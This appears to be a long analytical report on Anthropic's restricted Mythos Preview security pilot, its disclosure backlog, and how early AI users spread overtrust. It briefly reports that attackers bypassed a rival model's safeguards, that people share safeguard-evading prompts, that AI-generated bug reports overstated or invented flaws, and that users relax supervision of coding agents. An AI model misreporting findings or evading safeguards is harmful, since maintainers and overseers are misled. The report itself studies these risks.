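Anthropic reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times what Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6, though Mozilla may also have searched longer or looked at different code.

Mozilla fixed every flaw in that count. It owns the code, employs people who understand it and decides when to release new versions, so it didn't have to persuade outside maintainers to act on reports. Few organisations that depend on open-source software are in that position.

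Anthropic has described its own procedure for handling flaws in open-source software in more detail than any partner's. Anthropic or one of six outside security firms first reproduces the flaw and reassesses its severity, then checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report for the project's maintainers, the people who look after its code.

By 22 May, the reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They rejected 165 as not real and judged another 493 to be real but less serious. Without this review, maintainers would have received false or overstated reports for about 38% of these flaws.

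There is less evidence about whether the partners checked the model's output. Apart from the outside help with sorting that Anthropic mentioned in June, the main evidence is that Cloudflare's team considered the model's false alarm rate better than that of human testers. These accounts suggest that partners checked the output, but both come from organisations with reason to present the project as a success. The number of flaws reported does not show whether partners checked them, because a careless team would also report many.

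### What Anthropic passed on

In May, Anthropic began offering the tools that it and its partners had used to qualifying customers' security teams on request. The package had three parts:

- skills that Anthropic and its partners had written for common tasks
- a harness, which is software that guides the model through mapping a program, dividing up the search, checking the findings and writing reports
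- a threat model builder, which identifies the parts of a program that attackers are most likely to target

Cisco, a Glasswing partner, published its Foundry Security Spec so that others could build an evaluation system like its own. This is the clearest case of a named partner sharing its method with outsiders, although publication doesn't show that anyone has used it.

Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* describes open-source skills that the company has also released for sorting and repairing flaws. Teams that copy them get steps for checking the work as well as for doing it quickly. With the sorting skill, Claude confirms that an attacker could exploit each flaw and merges reports with the same cause. With the patching skill, it looks for the same mistake elsewhere in the program, then writes a small repair and a test for the team to review.

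Anthropic also gave outsiders advice that did not come from the pilot. It advised software makers to release patches faster, and network defenders to test and install them sooner, require multi-factor login and keep thorough logs. Anthropic acknowledged that this advice was not new. Some organisations had known about it and ignored it for years, but Glasswing made it more urgent.

### Whether outsiders adopted the methods

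The best evidence of use outside Glasswing comes from Claude Security, a code scanner. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic explained that companies were fixing their own code, which is faster than asking volunteers to fix theirs.

Some careful practices are built into the scanner. For each finding, it gives its confidence that the flaw is real, the likely impact and the steps to reproduce it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*. SecurityWeek reported that a person must approve any fix before a company deploys it. Customers therefore follow this part of the method even if they have never heard of Glasswing. But a count of patches does not show how closely anyone read them before approving them.

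It is also unclear how much the pilot users contributed to the scanner. *Claude Security* credits the research behind the scanner to Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, including competitions, work with national laboratories and searches of production code. Outsiders may therefore have learned more from Anthropic's researchers than from the pilot users.

*Anthropic's open-source framework for AI-powered vulnerability discovery*, a discussion started by binyu, drew 105 comments within hours. One experienced commenter compared such tools to the jigs that woodworkers make for their own shops, and advised readers to take ideas from the framework and build their own. This is sensible for an expert, who knows which steps matter, but a beginner might keep the search for flaws and leave out the checking.

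Security companies have continued to join Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. In *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*, Lagonsin (2026) reported that ArmorCode would use its access to study how separate flaws combine into larger risks. This does not indicate that ArmorCode copied an earlier partner's method.

Researchers have already traced how agent skills spread between projects on GitHub. They could get better evidence by looking for copies of Anthropic's sorting and patching skills in the same way, and checking whether people who edited the skills kept the instructions to reproduce each flaw and test each repair.

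Google and OpenAI do not appear to have published comparable totals for their partners. Glasswing is therefore almost the only case where outsiders can follow flaws from discovery to repair, and they can do so only for Anthropic's scans of open-source software.

### Why repairs fell behind

A model can find software flaws much faster than people can deal with them. Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real, tell the right maintainer, and write and test a fix. Then every organisation that uses the software has to install the new version.

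The table compares Anthropic's open-source scans on two dates. The May totals for disclosures and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard Anthropic maintains (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
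| Reported without independent review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of those reports are probably false alarms, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so the real backlog is somewhat smaller than these figures.

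Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, reached a harsher conclusion in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), where he counted 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings. He took the 217 from entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard listed 629 patches on the same date. The 37,966 findings included all possible flaws, most of which maintainers had never received, so the low proportion of fixes reflects the queue for review more than maintainers' willingness to make repairs.

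Garrity also objected that entries marked as duplicates had risen from 2 to 1,670 in two months, and took this as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Anthropic marks a flaw as withdrawn if someone outside already knew about it, so the duplicates show wasted effort within Anthropic's scans more than competition from outsiders.

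He had better reason to question Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real. That percentage includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix, perhaps because an attacker could never reach the faulty code. A finding can count as a success for the model even if it is of no use to the maintainer.

The security company Tuskira analyzed the May figures and found that the median maintainer acknowledged a report within about five hours, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). But Anthropic was reporting about 25 flaws a day while maintainers were repairing about 1.5, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

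A patch protects only those who have installed it. Tuskira estimated that companies would take three to five months after a private report to have the patch running. Companies commonly spend two to six weeks just testing a new version of an ordinary software package, because a stricter check can reject input that used to work and one upgrade can force several others.

Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches as well as find flaws. This saves time writing patches but adds review work. The Hacker News cited findings by 1Password and Veracode that AI-written patches can introduce new security risks, so someone still has to review them.

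### What happened to human review as volume grew

Anthropic's review of possible flaws did not keep up with its scans. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that by 8 October the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed about 6,000 by hand. By 2 November the number of possible flaws had grown by nearly 9,000 to 37,966, but outside firms had reviewed only 6,376, a few hundred more than the October figure.

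Any pilot user can end up with more model output than its staff can properly check. Suppose a security team has time to check 40 findings a week properly. If the model starts producing 400, the team can leave 90% of them unread, spend a tenth as long on each, hire more people, or let software do most of the checking. The team's checking may look careful in the first month of a pilot only because the volume is still manageable.

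Anthropic responded on 8 October by launching OSS Scanner, a free service that sends a model's findings to open-source projects without human review, leaving maintainers to check them. The service is voluntary and intended for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA* (2026) reported that, by launch, projects had submitted 116 requests to enrol and Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who wanted them.

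Early results varied widely. Penetration testers examined 97 high- and critical-severity findings from 48 projects and judged only one invalid. Another 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, which supports widely used encryption software, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He found them especially useful when they included a working exploit, because an engineer could verify the flaw immediately.

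Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had a worse experience. He received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November. Of those 34, he judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity, while nine still needed a decision.

These results don't necessarily conflict. The testers looked at about two serious findings per project, while Stenberg looked at dozens from one. If the model misunderstands what a project promises to protect, it can repeat that mistake in many reports. Anthropic has acknowledged that reports can contain such misunderstandings and overstate severity. Maintainers can now tell the scanner which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity. This should help, but they need time to write those instructions.

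OSS Scanner gives maintainers quicker warning and more control, but it also gives outsiders the model's findings without the independent review that made the early reports more reliable. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argued that finding and disclosing flaws is likely to fail unless someone also helps the projects respond. A maintainer with paid help could benefit from the scanner, while one who works alone on weekends might do better to ask for verified reports only.

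### How long the defenders' advantage lasted

Anthropic's June forecast implied that many rivals would match Mythos Preview between December 2026 and June 2027. Anthropic also hoped Glasswing could help give defenders a permanent advantage.

The first part of the prediction came true early, at least for one company. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic that comparable models had "now arrived" (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could also build complete cyberattacks without human help. In Anthropic's simulated tests, attackers using simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

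Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so its judgment of Zhipu's safeguards needs outside support. CAISI, the US government's testing body, had published its own assessment on 17 September and rated GLM-5.3 highly for cyber capability among models with public weights.

The original partners had less than six months' head start, and those who joined in June had less than four. This gave defenders useful time, but many repairs were unfinished when it ended. Even on 2 November, about 88% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers had no known patch.

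A repaired flaw stays repaired, so Mozilla's users will keep benefiting from those 271 fixes whatever models attackers obtain. Developers can also scan new code before they release it, while attackers usually have to wait until it is public. These lasting advantages help an organisation that can check and repair its software quickly much more than a hospital running an old program whose supplier rarely updates it.

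There is little evidence so far that attackers have used the flaws. VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them. Garrity took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but it could also mean that maintainers fixed the flaws in time or that attackers had not yet tried to use them.

Publishing a fix can help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic's security team reported that Mythos Preview had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the core of Windows into working exploits within hours, at an estimated cost of about $2,000 each. Organisations that take weeks to install an update are exposed during that time.

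Anthropic has since shortened its own deadlines. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it announced on 16 November that it would give maintainers 30 days, down from 90, before publishing a high- or critical-severity flaw, and 45 days before publishing any other flaw. The change applies to flaws reported from 1 January 2027. Anthropic will also wait 30 days instead of 45 after a patch before sharing full technical details. It said different models were increasingly finding the same flaws, so it no longer expected a flaw to stay secret for months.

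That reasoning is sound, but the new deadline is much shorter than the three to five months that Tuskira estimated companies need. Anthropic had already held off publishing some serious flaws after the old 90-day limit, giving their maintainers another 30 days. It will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as systems that run critical infrastructure. It also plans to keep sending guidance and, where possible, a suggested patch with each report. This saves maintainers some writing, though they still have just as much to check.

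## How early use can spread overtrust and misuse

Early users can also mislead later ones. They may exaggerate how much a model helps, stop checking its work, present their access as proof of their own security, or send poor work to people who have to deal with it. Most of the evidence comes from AI tools that were never limited to a vetted group, so restricted pilots do not always cause these problems.

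### What early users of Copilot reported

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in office programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook. Microsoft (2023) first tested it with 20 large customers, including Chevron and General Motors. When Microsoft invited more companies to join, it cited those customers' "overwhelming feedback" that Copilot could revolutionise work.

In October 2023, Microsoft began surveying users in this Early Access Program. Of the 297 people whose answers it counted, 70% said Copilot made them more productive and 77% did not want to give it up. They reported saving an average of 14 minutes a day, a cautious estimate because Microsoft counted "5–10 minutes" as five.

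Microsoft surveyed only people who had used Copilot for at least three weeks, and it asked about Copilot in Word only if they used it there daily or weekly. The finding that 85% reached a good first draft faster therefore leaves out anyone who had tried it in Word and given up. A company deciding whether to buy Copilot could easily assume that the 85% applies to all users.

Microsoft also ran timed tests, which support some of the claims. It gave 147 people three office tasks. Those with Copilot finished in about 30 minutes and the others in about 42, with no significant difference in accuracy. In another test, 60 Microsoft employees summarised a meeting they had missed. Those with Copilot took 11 minutes and included 11 of the 15 important details, while the others took 43 minutes and included 12. But Microsoft picked the tasks, and in a real job people also have to work out which tasks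 Copilot is good for.

### What the British civil service found

A year later, the British government gave Copilot to 20,000 staff, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*. The staff estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day (Werner, 2025, *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains*). One participating department checked such estimates against people's actual work.

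The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licences, about 70% of which went to volunteers and the rest to staff chosen at random. Of the 300 people who kept diaries, 72% said they were satisfied. Volunteers were not significantly more satisfied than randomly chosen staff, which suggests that enthusiasm for AI did not produce the good ratings. But only about 54 of the 300 had been chosen at random, and staff who disliked Copilot may not have bothered to return a diary.

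People recorded how long each task took and guessed how long it would have taken without Copilot. They reported saving two hours per data analysis task. The saving fell to 0.6 hours after the department counted unused results, and tasks people did only because they had Copilot, as extra work.

Researchers also watched staff do set exercises. People who analysed data in Excel with Copilot took about 25 minutes and scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while those without it took about 21 minutes and scored 2.7. Copilot users summarised reports more accurately than those without it, and took 13 minutes instead of 42. Each group had only two or three people, so differences in skill could explain either result.

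The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive, though it had collected little data on the question. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement.

Those colleagues also told the department that successful examples from the pilot would help them decide whether to use Copilot. Only six took part in these interviews, but their answers are direct evidence that later users look to a pilot's reports. An analyst who had seen only the diaries might have started using Copilot for data analysis, one of the tasks it handled worst under observation.

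### The gap between felt and measured speed

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a more rigorous comparison, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI for each one.

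The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, according to times they had recorded themselves. Economists and machine learning researchers had also wrongly predicted savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

| Users | What they reported | What a timed comparison found |
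|---|---|---|
| Copilot early access users, 2023 | 73% completed tasks faster | Other people finished three office tasks in 29% less time |
| British civil servants analysing data, 2024 | 0.6 hours saved per task, after adjustments | Copilot users took about 4.5 minutes longer in an Excel exercise |
| Open-source programmers, 2025 | Tasks took 20% less time | Tasks took 19% more time |

The last row is the most informative because it compares what people believed about a set of tasks with how long those tasks took them.

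The 19% slowdown is out of date as a measure of AI tools. In February 2026, METR (2026) published a follow-up with 57 programmers. AI now cut task times by an estimated 18% for the ten who had taken part in the first trial and by an estimated 4% for the new recruits. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

METR thought the true saving was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, so the trial missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. The programmers may have refused because AI really helped them, or because they overestimated its help as before. This makes the effect of AI hard to measure once people are used to it.

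People may still be overestimating their gains. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable to their employers, perhaps because they were spending some of their time on work that mattered less. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect published work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

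An individual's accurate report can also leave out problems for others. *Vibe Coding (2026)*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records that the software company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster. A programmer who finishes early may honestly report a gain while a colleague spends longer reviewing the code.

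The strongest reason to value early users' testimony is that they care about more than speed. In the British pilot, neurodivergent staff were more likely than others to recommend Copilot, and someone with a hearing disability could relax in meetings without fear of missing something. Users are the best judges of that kind of benefit, but they are worse at judging speed and accuracy. Their approval can also mislead a developer, as it did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

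The programmers in METR's study overestimated their gains from AI tools that anyone could buy, so this error can occur without a restricted pilot. But a pilot can make it harder to correct, because outsiders can't test the model and have to rely on reports from users the developer chose.

### How supervision changes with experience

Users who check an AI tool carefully at first may stop as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, a coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action, such as running a command, unless they turned on automatic approval.

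New users automatically approved everything the agent did in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%, according to Blockchain News. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (the work it does before handing back to the user), compared with 5% for new users.

The longest turns also got longer. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was steady, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic took this as a sign of growing trust, but acknowledged that some users may have been adjusting the settings to suit themselves, according to the copy of the study in The Greek Courier (2026).

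These figures don't show that any particular person became less careful. The data on automatic approval covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study the following February. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start, and more cautious people may have used the tool less or stopped using it.

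Users who approve fewer of an agent's steps may be trusting it too much or supervising it better. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to repair a program, and step 150 deletes a file that it should have kept. One user approves every step but has stopped reading them by then. Another lets the agent run, watches it and stops it when something looks odd. A third lets it run without watching. The second user supervises best but has the same approval setting as the third.

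The increase in interruptions suggests that many experienced users are more like the second. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reported that experienced users stepped in more often when something seemed unusual. But people who approve each step can stop a bad one by refusing it. With automatic approval, they have to interrupt, so some of the increase would happen even if experienced users paid no more attention than before.

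Researchers could test this directly by planting harmful steps in some sessions and comparing how many experienced and less experienced users stopped. If experienced users caught more, their lighter checking would be a skill worth teaching, but if they caught fewer, it would be overtrust.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* later announced that on most of its plans the agent now works without asking the user to approve each step. Users had been approving 97% of requests, which Anthropic took as a sign that manual review can become a habit. That may be right, but careful users would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic offers better evidence in its claim that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested.

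Anthropic also noted that teams at Adobe and Gusto already used auto mode by default, and that business users who adopted it submitted about 25% more code changes. These teams chose auto mode themselves, so they may have been more productive anyway. Their example could still persuade others, because people readily copy well-known companies and because the experiments on norms suggest that easy procedures outlast tedious ones.

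Claude Code was publicly available throughout, so a restricted pilot did not cause this shift. The larger risk is that a developer bases its defaults on what experienced users prefer. Beginners are then interrupted just as rarely, but haven't learned to recognize a suspicious step. If auto mode is as safe as Anthropic says, they may still be better off than when they clicked "approve" by habit.

### Admission as a badge

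Some companies advertise their admission to a restricted programme as a benefit to their own customers. Interact Software (2026), which sells companies private websites for their staff, announced on 28 October that its security team had joined Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and could use Claude Mythos 5.1. It said its customers would benefit from additional defensive AI.

The chief executive of Data Ingenious, the Indian email software company that announced its access in November, went further, writing on X that Mythos 5.2 security was "now delivered to our customers". But The Tech Portal reported that the company's statement made the rollout subject to technical validation and Anthropic's conditions. The company did not say who on its staff could use the model.

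Anthropic checks the applicant, but a customer could easily conclude that it had approved these companies' products. Interact joined at the Defense Access level, the easiest to qualify for. The published requirements don't include inspecting the software an applicant sells, so a company with badly flawed software can be admitted, and it may need the model more than most.

A badge helps buyers only if it is harder for careless companies to get than for careful ones. Red Team Access comes closer to meeting this condition because it requires evidence of competence, but that evidence concerns an applicant's staff and procedures more than its product.

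The announcements contain some useful information. Searching its code with a strong model probably makes a company safer. Interact also said that it would handle the findings through its existing process for security fixes and would not use customers' data in the tests. It had a good reason to withhold details of flaws that attackers could use, but it could have reported how many serious flaws it had found and how quickly it had fixed them. A buyer would learn much more from those figures than from the name of the model.

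Because access to Mythos is restricted, customers may mistake a company's admission for certification of its products. If anyone could use the model, announcing access would impress few customers. Anthropic could reduce the confusion by requiring members to name their tier and state that admission does not certify their products. There is no public evidence yet that customers have relaxed their own checks because of such an announcement.

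### Machine-written bug reports at curl

The data-transfer tool curl shows how a bad habit among AI users can burden other people. From April 2019 the project paid bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws. AI then made it easy to write a convincing report without understanding the code. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, began complaining about such reports in early 2024, according to Briefly's *Curl shutters bug bounty program to stop AI slop*.

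He tried several remedies, according to LWN's account of one of his talks. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could return the next day with a new account. Public shaming worked a little better but did not stop the reports.

The project ended the rewards on 31 January 2026. It had concluded that they gave people "too strong incentives" to invent problems, as TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reported. But Tsai (2026), in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, noted that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

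Report quality then improved quickly. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports were no longer a problem by April, even though almost every report now involved AI. About 15% to 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from ending the rewards, because curl had also changed the website where it received reports, and AI models had improved.

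The better reports created a different problem because there were so many. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, wrote that he was spending almost all his time on them. He already worked about 50 hours a week, and his wife was now worried about how much he was working. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities, a record for the project, were waiting for the next release.

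In July the curl maintainers took a break. They closed the reporting form and the security email address until 3 August, as Stenberg had announced in *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*. They also delayed the next release by two weeks. For a month, anyone who found a dangerous flaw in curl, which runs on billions of devices, could not report it through the usual channels.

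Curl's users have also gained a lot from AI. AI tools led to 200 to 300 fixes over eight to ten months. Later in the year, Stenberg brought a release forward because one report revealed a serious flaw, and the new version also fixed 21 lesser vulnerabilities.

Complaints about AI-assisted bug reports began two years before Claude Mythos Preview, and curl stopped paying rewards for bug reports more than two months before Anthropic announced that model, so a restricted pilot did not start the problem. Some people who sent these reports may have copied early users who boasted of finding flaws with AI, but nobody has traced whom they learned from, and the hope of a reward is enough to explain much of what they did. People also publish prompts that get around chatbots' safeguards, which lets others misuse chatbots in ways they could not have worked out themselves.

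### Why experts' success transfers poorly

Stenberg's experience with Mythos shows how much an expert adds to a model's results. He accepted an offer of access through the Linux Foundation but never received it, so someone who already had access scanned curl for him. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team spent several hours checking them and agreed with one, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was an ordinary bug.

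In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) assessed 45 findings from Anthropic's OSS Scanner. He accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, because the recommended change would have created the vulnerability the finding described. Stenberg recognised the mistake, but a user who trusted the model could have made the software less safe by applying the change.

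The same model can therefore look much better when an expert uses it. Suppose an expert can rule out 90% of the 40 findings that weren't vulnerabilities. That leaves nine findings, five of them real. If the expert then writes that the model found five vulnerabilities, readers learn what it can do but not how much checking the result took. A beginner who copies the expert's prompt gets all 45 findings and can't rule any out.

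O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports similar evidence from researchers at Harvard Business School, who asked 78 workers to use AI for tasks outside their own field. AI helped everyone equally with brainstorming, but people whose skills were far from the field did 13% worse than experts in it when carrying out the work.

Other studies have found that beginners gain the most from AI. Microsoft's *Generative AI in Real World Workplaces* (2024) reports that call centre staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour, and that the gains went mainly to new and less skilled workers. In one of Microsoft's own tests, early-career security analysts were 44% more accurate with Copilot for Security.

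These results are compatible if the outcome depends on how easily someone can tell that an answer is wrong. Call-centre customers usually say so when advice doesn't work. The new analysts had some training and did set tasks whose answers researchers could mark. A clinic that installs a faulty repair may get no warning until an attacker finds the flaw.

Experts' results can mislead beginners after any kind of release, but a restricted pilot makes this more likely, because nearly all the early results come from people chosen for their skill. Developers could help by publishing how many of a model's findings pilot users rejected and how many hours the checking took. Anthropic has published the number of rejected findings, though not the hours, for its own scans of open-source software, but neither figure for its partners' work.
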